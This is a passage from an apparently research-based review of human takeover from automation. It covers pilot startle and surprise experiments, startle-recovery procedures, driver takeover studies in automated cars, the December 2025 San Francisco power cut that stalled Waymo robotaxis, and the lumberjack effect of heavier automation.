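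The experiment cannot prove that manual control was responsible, because each event either always required it or never did. The engine failure also differed from the lightning strike in its sounds, its timing and the way the aircraft moved. To isolate the effect of manual control, researchers would have to run the same event with and without the need for it. The pattern is still relevant to takeovers, because a person who takes over from automation has to start controlling the system at the moment of the failure.

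### Why experienced pilots slowed less

Pilots with more flying hours had smaller increases in reaction time (a correlation of −0.60). Chen and colleagues suggested that experienced pilots can rely on well-practised procedures, which use less of their attention under stress. This is plausible and consistent with Bainbridge's argument that skill depends on practice.

But the correlation uses each pilot's general level of slowing across all eight flights, including the two in which nothing went wrong. It may therefore show only that experienced pilots had more attention to spare whenever they flew, not that emergencies disrupted them less. Age and flying hours were also too closely related for the experiment to separate their effects.

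Experience does not seem to stop pilots from being startled or surprised. When Chen combined data from 89 airline pilots in four earlier simulator studies, flying hours had no significant effect on the startle, surprise, stress or mental workload they reported. Pilots who were generally more anxious did report more stress. The earlier studies used unvalidated rating questions, so they could have missed a small effect. Together, the two results suggest that experience helps pilots mainly by making flying easier.

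### What 49 milliseconds means for a real emergency

A difference of 49 milliseconds is about a twentieth of a second, and the estimated difference between the lowest and highest possible startle scores is only about a fifth of a second. Delays this small might seem irrelevant compared with the 11 or 12 seconds that the pilots on the two 737 MAX accident flights took to make their first trim correction.

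The figure measures the delay in deciding whether a number is odd or even, averaged over the correct answers in a 28-second block, which is much narrower than a takeover. The researchers counted missed numbers against accuracy but left them out of the reaction time. During the engine failure, the share of correct answers fell by 30 percentage points, so reaction time alone underestimates how absorbed the pilots were. The number task also could not measure how long a pilot would take to choose the right checklist or abandon the wrong explanation.

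The pilots had reason to expect trouble, since the researchers had explained the terms startle and surprise before the first flight. The simulator also could not reproduce the fear of dying, and the researchers thought that startle was probably weaker than in a real emergency. They suggested that stronger stimuli, or having colleagues watch and assess the pilots, might reduce the difference. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing at a constant rate as startle intensifies, so multiplying the 49 milliseconds to predict behaviour in a real emergency would be a mistake.

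### A laboratory test in which startle did no harm

A laboratory experiment in France found no overall impairment from startle. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) tested 34 people on mental arithmetic while playing either startling or ordinary control sounds. In the easy version, participants said whether a calculation was correct. In the hard version, they said whether the current result matched the one from two calculations before.

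The researchers combined speed and accuracy on the first three calculations after each sound into one measure of efficiency. Overall, efficiency did not differ significantly between startling and control sounds. In the hard version, participants did slightly better after a startling sound. Twenty-two of the 34 participants were visibly startled at least once.

Schwartz and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that the sounds caused only moderate stress, which led people to try harder when the task was difficult. Measurements of blood oxygen in the brain gave this some support, since activity after startling sounds was higher in the frontal areas than in the parietal areas. But the frontal increase over the control sounds was not quite statistically significant.

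Participants in the experiment heard the startling sound six times, so it may have been threatening only the first time. The researchers did not ask how startled anyone felt, and averaging over three calculations could hide a very brief lapse. Participants with higher general anxiety did worse on the hard task after startling sounds, but this analysis was exploratory and had low statistical power.

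Chen and colleagues proposed that people can compensate quickly for a startle when they feel safe and have only one task. A pilot in flight has to control the aircraft and deal with the event at the same time, and may have no effort to spare. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people the same startle with and without a second task or a threat. For now, the two experiments suggest that the harm depends more on what the person has to do next than on the startle itself.

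### Trials of short recovery procedures

Some airlines now teach pilots a short routine for recovering from startle or surprise. It is meant to interrupt their first impulse, lower their stress and get them to gather information before deciding what to do. One version, COOL, stands for Calm down, Observe, Outline and Lead. The pilot takes a deep breath, relaxes the shoulders and arms, calls out the main instrument readings, analyses the problem, and then makes a plan and acts.

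Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, trained 12 airline pilots to use COOL and tested them alone in a motion simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft. *Testing the applicability of a checklist-based startle management method in the simulator* also describes 12 pilots who learned the method and then flew four scenarios with startling events. The pilots carried out the full method 90 to 100% of the time and rated its usefulness 4 out of 5 on average. They considered the first two steps, calming down and observing, its core.

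The trials also showed that a procedure meant to improve later decisions can make a pilot's first response worse. Landman told PsyPost, in *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020), that high stress or eagerness led some pilots to start the procedure too soon after a problem occurred and to concentrate on its steps instead of more urgent problems. Others found it too complex and distracting. If the aircraft is about to stall, for example, a pilot who takes a deep breath before lowering the nose delays the most important action.

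Researchers then tried a simpler version called ABC, for Aviate, Breathe and Check. Pilots first control the flight path, and calm themselves only once the aircraft is safe. *Easy as ABC* describes a trial with 25 airline pilots, again in a simulator of a small propeller aircraft. According to *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, 13 learned the procedure, 12 formed a control group, and both groups flew the same scenarios. The procedure had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort.

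The training may still have been useful despite that result. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, received ground training on startle and surprise, so the comparison tested only what the mnemonic added. With 25 pilots, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit. After sudden upsets, pilots were more likely to use ABC than pilots in the earlier research were to use COOL. The new version therefore seems easier to apply, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps pilots fly better.

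*Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reported more favourable results. Assessors used a list of observable behaviours to judge how pilots handled unexpected events in a simulator. Pilots trained in a recovery technique were better at collecting information and assessing the situation. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone, and airlines could fit the combination into their existing training sessions. Better information gathering and assessment are useful for reframing, but they do not necessarily make a takeover faster or safer.

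### Recovery procedures in real flights and whole crews

Evidence from outside the simulator still comes only from pilots' own accounts. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten pilots from an airline that teaches a "reset" adapted from EASA's method. The pilot announces the reset, presses back into the seat, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the muscles, and checks on the other pilot. The crew then rebuilds its understanding of the situation by calling out everything it observes before drawing conclusions.

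All ten liked the method, and one said it had helped the crew notice a warning light they had missed. But they seldom used it in full, and they often felt an urge to act at once. Vlaskamp and colleagues described a "startle paradox", in which pilots under more stress need the reset more but find it harder to begin. In an upset or an emergency descent, there may be no time for a reset, so the researchers suggested doing it after the aircraft has recovered.

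The pilots saw no real benefit in using the method for automation surprises. One estimated that in 90% of such cases the crew fully understands what is happening and had simply expected something else. That may be true of everyday cases, but a reset might still help in the rare ones where the crew does not understand the automation. The pilots all came from the same airline, seven of the ten were instructors, and they described events from memory, sometimes long afterwards. Some described the bad effects of a surprise but said they had not used the method because they weren't really surprised.

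The step they valued most was checking on the other pilot. One said that if he hadn't asked, the two would have carried on separately, because his colleague was still absorbed in what had happened. A startled person may not recognise their own state, so a colleague may be the only one who can. Few experiments can test this because most don't use whole crews. The pilots in the stall experiment, the spoken-number experiment and the 2020 COOL trial all flew alone.

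Such experiments miss what a second pilot can do when the first is startled. In February 2020 an Airbus A350 was approaching Paris-Orly in good weather when a windshear warning, which signals a dangerous change in the wind, surprised the crew at 1,350 feet. The copilot began to abandon the landing but then stopped responding for several minutes. The captain took control, dealt with a low-energy alert caused by the copilot's unannounced action, and recovered the aircraft. The BEA named startle and surprise as a contributing factor. A pilot flying alone would have had nobody to take over, but a second pilot can also be startled or misread the situation, as happened on Air France 447. Researchers would need to test many complete crews to learn how often one pilot's recovery makes up for the other's failure.

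## Drivers taking back control from automated cars

Drivers who take over from an automated car usually have no copilot, no simulator training and only a few seconds to react. Researchers have tested far more drivers than pilots, mostly in driving simulators. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that uses sound, light or vibration.

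### The usual experiment

In a typical experiment, a simulated Level 3 car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or plays a game. The car then meets something it can't handle, such as crashed vehicles blocking the lane, and requests a takeover. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, participants could read on a side screen, and after the request they had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on it. Some experiments allow much more time. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers could be allowed to sleep on a reclined seat, and the car gave 30 seconds' warning before it stopped.

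Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that researchers generally count an input once the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Takeover quality covers what happens next, such as how sharply the driver steers and how close the car comes to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

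Researchers need to measure both the speed and the quality of a takeover because drivers can respond quickly but badly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers with a high workload and little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore scored reaction time, the driver's own rating and the objective quality of the driving separately, across nine combinations of traffic density and other tasks.

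### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when it requests a takeover because a lorry has stopped in its lane 210 metres ahead. This gives the driver seven seconds, a common time budget in experiments. Two drivers each look up from a phone and, 2.7 seconds after the request, turn the wheel slightly. They have the same takeover time and are both 129 metres from the lorry.

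The first driver has understood that the lorry is stationary and brakes hard at once. If the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, it stops in about 56 metres, with 73 metres to spare. The second driver thinks the car has merely stopped detecting the lane markings, and concentrates on keeping it straight. She realises 5.5 seconds after the request, when the lorry is 45 metres away, that it isn't moving. Traffic in the next lane prevents her from swerving. She brakes as hard as the first driver, but hits the lorry at about 48 km/h.

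The second driver took control well within the time budget, but with the wrong frame. An experiment that recorded only takeover time would have scored the two responses as equal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a similar result from a study by Gruden and colleagues, in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

Liang and colleagues propose that designers calculate the time budget as the expected takeover time plus a buffer for everything the driver still has to do. In the studies that allowed the calculation, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first input, and the recommended budgets left them another six seconds. But drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

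### What changes takeover time

In an early review of 25 studies, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that takeover times averaged about three seconds and time budgets averaged 6.4 seconds. They also reported that takeovers in non-critical conditions took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Because of this long tail, Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution of takeover times, not only an average.

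Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why the times varied, they compared conditions within the same experiment, which kept most other factors equal.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time (seconds) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
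| A longer time budget | +1.35 | Six or more |
| A device held in the hand | +1.33 | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 | Four or five |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 | Four or five |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 | Six or more |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 | Four or five |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 | Six or more |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 | Six or more |
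| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 | Four or five |

Drivers who have more time to take over respond later, partly because they don't need to hurry, and they use the time to check the mirrors or adjust their position. Holding a device slows drivers because they have to put it down and move an arm before steering. Traffic adds about half a second because the driver has to work out where the other vehicles are.

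Because of repetition, these averages are probably shorter than the response times of drivers whose cars fail on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver on the road may never have faced a failure before.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time to record. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers and those who do nothing, so Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to decide what time budget is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

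### When the car gives no warning

When automation fails silently, the driver gets no takeover request. The driver has to notice that something is wrong and decide that the automation won't deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments, carried out with Volvo, in which drivers found the second step harder.

In the two experiments that tested this most directly, 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation. The car followed another vehicle almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed, even though they were looking at the object.

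The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, reminded them to stay attentive, and required 30 of them to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same drivers more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that this requirement led to neither earlier responses nor fewer crashes. Some of the drivers who were allowed to drive hands-free hit the object without touching the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the automation to act.

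Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the automation. They gave this rating after the event, so the outcome may have influenced it, but the pattern fits what they said about their expectations. Pipkorn and colleagues call the event a system limitation, because the car was working as designed, and reserve "silent failure" for malfunctions, though the driver gets no warning in either case.

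Drivers did much better in another test-track experiment, reported in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020). The car requested a takeover shortly before the hazard came into view, and every driver resumed control and avoided the hazard. They drove about as well as they did after a period of manual driving. Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of a warning, because this one used a different system and the drivers had not been supervising it. They had also already taken back control by the time they had to respond to the hazard.

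An automated car can warn of a failure too late for the driver to act. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two production-type cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Hardly any driver could use a warning that short, so these failures were effectively silent.

### How much depends on expecting the failure

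*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment on how drivers respond to silent failures. In each 15-second trial, an automated car on a bend began to drift, sometimes very slightly and sometimes fast enough to need prompt action. Drivers had to keep the car on the road, and took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. They left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

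Expectation probably explains much of the gap between 0.25% and 28%. Simulator participants knew that the car might drift and practised dozens of times, whereas drivers on the test track experienced one failure after half an hour without any. The test track is closer to ordinary driving in this respect. However, the track test involved a single type of event at close range, so 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers miss failures in traffic.

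For each additional second before the car would leave the road, drivers in the simulator responded about 0.64 seconds later and kept the other 0.36 seconds as extra margin. When they also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of speech, they lost about a tenth of a second of margin and steered about 12% less sharply.

The same person's responses also varied a lot from one trial to the next. These differences accounted for about 61% of the variation, and differences between people for about 35%. A driver who copes well with one failure may therefore respond late to another. Mole and colleagues used these figures to model plausible failures on real roads, and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes despite the good results in the simulator.

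Expectation is also a problem in newer experiments. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. The researchers had warned participants that the system might misdetect objects and cause collisions. This design is useful for studying how an alert driver intervenes, but less useful for estimating how many unsuspecting drivers would miss the failure.

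### Making a silent failure visible

A car that has missed a hazard cannot warn the driver about it, but it can continuously display what it has detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. One display, projected onto the road view, drew boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another drew the car's planned path, a third combined the two, and a control group had neither. During a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the path might run through the hazard.

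The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, while the planned path did more to improve their trust. The displays appeared to improve takeovers mainly by improving awareness. This approach is promising because it helps with the step that went wrong on the Volvo test track, where drivers saw the object but assumed the car had detected it too. The evidence is still limited, because the study tested four display conditions in both daylight and darkness, with only about six drivers in each combination. Each driver also experienced six failures, so most of the failures can't have been a complete surprise.

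### Takeovers on real roads

In the largest recent study, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from recordings made in real traffic. Most of the drivers were using driver assistance that came with the car. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

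In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

The danger therefore often peaks after the driver has taken control, when a simulator experiment may already have stopped timing. The drivers didn't necessarily make matters worse, since a car closing on another will keep closing until the brakes take effect. The recordings include only takeovers that happened, so they cannot show how often a driver failed to notice a problem. Many also came from volunteers who shared their data, and who may be more interested in automation than most drivers.

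### Surprise and stress in drivers

The Volvo test-track study measured surprise differently from the pilot studies. Pipkorn and colleagues watched video of each driver and noted when the driver first seemed to recognise an unexpected event, for example by stretching their neck to see better. Drivers reacted sooner to the inflatable car than to the rubbish bag, but they started steering at about the same time in both cases. This again suggests that the delay came from deciding that they had to act.

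This method shows when a driver was surprised but not how strongly, and it cannot distinguish surprise from startle. Wang and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain and muscles, but they used the recordings to study attention and preparation for movement. Neither experiment can show whether a startled driver takes over worse than a calm one. The simulator experiments with pilots are better evidence on that question.

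### What driving adds to the pilot evidence

The main advantage of the driving studies over the pilot studies is their sample size. With thousands of participants instead of a couple of dozen, researchers can measure the effects of time, distraction and repetition with some confidence. The participants are also closer to ordinary users of automation, although Zhang and colleagues noted that the simpler simulators are mostly at universities, where the participants are often students. The Volvo result is especially valuable because it shows people failing to take over from a system they had been told to supervise.

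But drivers in these experiments have no colleague to notice their misunderstandings and no page of fault messages to work through, and the event is over within seconds. The studies therefore reveal little about a long emergency like the one on Qantas 32, and they can't show what professional training would achieve. Zhang and colleagues recommended that researchers put more effort into preparing drivers to take over and less into inventing new kinds of takeover request.

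Cars can also fall back on stopping, which aircraft in flight cannot do. Pipkorn described draft United Nations rules for a low-speed automated system. If the driver did not respond to a request to take over, the system would have to begin a manoeuvre to reduce risk, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A car that can do this safely does not depend on a fast takeover, but it may still need a person to get it moving again.

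## The San Francisco power cut and Waymo's driverless cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that more than 130,000 customers lost power. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in the city. Many of its cars stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes and waited for human help, which came slowly. Unlike in the experiments with drivers, nobody had to take the wheel within seconds, but the stopped cars blocked streets that ambulances, fire engines and buses needed.

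The two most detailed accounts are filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services in the state. Waymo (2026) supplied figures for its fleet. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) drew on records from the city's transport, emergency management, fire and police departments. The CPUC was reviewing its rules at the time. The city wanted stricter rules and Waymo did not, so both had an interest in how the evening's events were portrayed.

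### What a car does at a dark signal, and what remote staff can do

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. A car can usually do this by itself, but sometimes it asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

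A car sends a question to a pool of agents, and one of them answers, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That can be enough if few cars need help at once. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot check how busy the agents normally are.

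In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo described a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. The tool is meant to move a car onto the shoulder of a fast road, and nobody had used it outside training. If a Waymo car doesn't move after receiving advice, somebody has to go to it. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

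A remote agent who confirms that a junction is safe takes over only that decision, and the car does the rest of the driving. A roadside crew or tow truck handles a full takeover, or a firefighter does if they are too slow.

### How the evening unfolded

The times below come mainly from the two filings. The start time of the main power cut is from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and the text messages are from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report.

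| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 | The main power cut begins |
| 2:20 | The first firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
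| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delays |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

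Service resumed on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power.

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. It did not explain why requests surged at about 5 p.m., several hours after the signals began to fail. The city's records contain earlier signs of difficulty, including the car at the substation and the first calls to the hotline. A few stopped cars were a reason to check for a wider problem, though they do not prove that the whole fleet was in trouble.

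Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Managers took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests about dark signals began to surge, and the cars still had to clear the streets after that. To suspend it when Koopman said they should have, managers would have had to notice the need for a takeover much sooner. Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in these requests, which suggests that managers previously had no such automatic warning.

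### Why a surge in requests stopped so many cars

The cars ran the same software and met the same problem, so they sent the same kind of query at the same time. Human drivers can also be slow and confused at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but each decides for themselves when to go, whereas Waymo's precaution sent many of these decisions to one pool of people.

Waymo did not include the number of requests or the waiting times in its filing, but a hypothetical example shows how such a queue forms. Suppose the agents can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes, even though the agents are working as fast as before.

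As on Qantas 32, too many alerts arrived at once. Here they were simple questions sent to many agents by a largely undamaged fleet, and each may have been easy to answer on its own.

Waymo also told Senator Markey that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. This seems inconsistent with its statement to the CPUC that cars wait for confirmation at dark signals, unless these checks are an exception. If they are, the fleet depended most on its remote staff in the situation that produced the most requests.

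A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. To clear such a jam, an agent may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising records obtained by the magazine Fast Company, described six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

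### How many cars got through and how many stopped

Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they had 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself.

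These figures show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but that long stops were still common, at nearly two for each car in the area. They do not give a failure rate for dark junctions, because other drivers, congestion or ordinary traffic may have caused some of the 1,593 stops. Waymo also did not say whether it counted a car that waited a long time for confirmation and then crossed as a success. If it did, the same junction could appear in both totals.

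Some reports gave the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

Crews had to retrieve the remaining cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars. The city found records of first responders moving a car in at least four incidents, but thought the true number was probably much higher because staff put their main duties before paperwork in an emergency.

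### The burden on the city's emergency services

The power cut had already made the city's staff busier. The 911 emergency line received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and most were not about driverless cars. Calls to the fire department rose by 58% over 24 hours, partly because people were stuck in lifts and the loss of power set off building alarms.

The stopped cars added to this work. Between 2 p.m. and midnight the city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line in total, most of it on hold.

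The fire department's records identify three emergency responses that the cars disrupted:

- At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Its crew met the stopped car on the way, and staff called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55.
- At a fire in Chinatown, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a car blocked a second one. The city had sent Waymo and other companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53.

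Neither filing reports that a stopped car injured anyone or that a delay led to a death, and the city did not say what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance. The evidence establishes blocked roads and delayed responses. A 40-minute ambulance delay is serious even if the patient came to no harm. Waymo acknowledged to the CPUC that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

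### One event, several weakened safeguards

The power cut is a clear example of common-cause failure. If a signal fails on an ordinary day, the car can cross by itself or ask an agent. If that doesn't work, first responders can call the hotline and a crew can collect the car. On 20 December, the power cut strained nearly all of these arrangements at once by darkening the signals, multiplying the requests to agents and increasing the traffic around the cars. The surge in requests also meant that hotline calls took longer to answer, according to SFCTA's summary of Waymo's evidence at a city hearing. The firefighters and dispatchers who became the last resort were also handling more emergencies than usual.

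Most of these safeguards were overloaded rather than broken. Unlike the debris on Qantas 32, the power cut did not disable the backup, because the agents worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A backup thousands of kilometres from an emergency can still fail if it is too small to serve everyone who needs it at once.

The hotline had problems before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency operations centre, dispatchers called Waymo five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company then too. The December surge explains why the hotline was so slow that evening, but Waymo had failed to fix the hotline in the six months before.

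### No evidence of startle

Nothing in the filings or the accounts of the hearing shows that startle or impaired judgement affected Waymo's staff. They contain no interviews with agents about their reactions, no measurements of stress and no examples of bad advice given during the power cut. A queue would produce long waits even if every agent were calm and accurate. The agents were also far from any danger, so there is little reason to assume they were startled.

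Remote staff can make mistakes. Senator Markey's office cited an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. That incident was separate from the power cut, and the senator's report does not attribute the error to startle or overload. The San Francisco case is evidence of slow takeover and common-cause failure, but it cannot be used to estimate how surprise affects the people who supervise automated cars.

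### Waymo's changes and the officials' response

Waymo attributed the delays to the unusual scale of the power cut and the backlog of requests. Besides the new alert, it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. This is a better remedy than extra agents alone because it deals with the cause of the surge, but it is specific to power cuts. An earthquake could put the cars in different unfamiliar situations, and Waymo would need to recognise that pattern as well.

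At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps". It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers. City officials wanted Waymo to build their messages about emergency scenes directly into its software, but the company did not commit to doing so. Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of emergency management, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

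The city asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wanted data on where cars stop and for how long, which would show whether they tend to block particular fire stations or bus routes. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. The CPUC has since issued a proposed decision in that rulemaking, but the decision takes effect only if the commissioners adopt it.

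Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by hotline within 30 seconds. This shortens only one part of the takeover, because the operator still needs a way to move the car.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No injuries were reported. The incident only partly tested Waymo's changes. The traffic lights had not failed, so it does not show whether the blackout update works, but the company still had trouble when many cars got stuck at once.

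In November, Waymo cars contributed to traffic jams during flooding. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the company suspended its San Francisco service the following week, before more storms arrived. Suspending service early leaves fewer cars to rescue at once, but it works only when someone can forecast the emergency. Mayor Lurie, who once championed Waymo, has warned the state that first responders could be blocked by large numbers of stalled cars in a real emergency. He demanded, "Prove it before you deploy it," as quoted by Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*.

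## Does heavier automation make the takeover worse?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars that needed help. Many researchers also suspect that the more a system does, the worse people perform when they suddenly have to do its work, a problem that extra staff would not solve. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice implies this, and researchers now call it the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands but falls harder the taller it is.

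The lumberjack effect is the claim that, among people who face the same automation failure, those who had more help from the automation should do better before the failure and worse after it than those who had less. This is more specific than saying that anyone is likely to do worse when help disappears.

### What counts as more automation

Researchers describe automation by the stages of work it takes over. In a hospital, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through an infusion pump. The system can do more or less within each stage. For example, it might list several treatments, choose one and wait for the doctor's approval, or start one without approval.

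A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. This definition only ranks systems, so it can't show that one is twice as automated as another. There is also no agreed way to rank a system that does nearly all of the diagnosis against one that does a little diagnosis and a little treatment.

### How more automation could weaken a takeover

People check a reliable system less often and spend the time on other tasks, so they may notice a failure late. Watching does not always prevent a crash, since some drivers on the Volvo test track hit an obstacle they were looking at.

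Automation could also reduce people's situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who chooses every action needs this knowledge all the time, but one who lets the system choose may not need it until the system fails. Psychologists have also found that people remember things better if they produced them themselves, and this may apply to decisions.

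Practised skill fades too, but too slowly for an experiment to wear down a skill that took years to build. Laboratory studies therefore mostly measure attention and awareness, since people can fall out of the loop within a single session. Evidence about skill has to come from people at work.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

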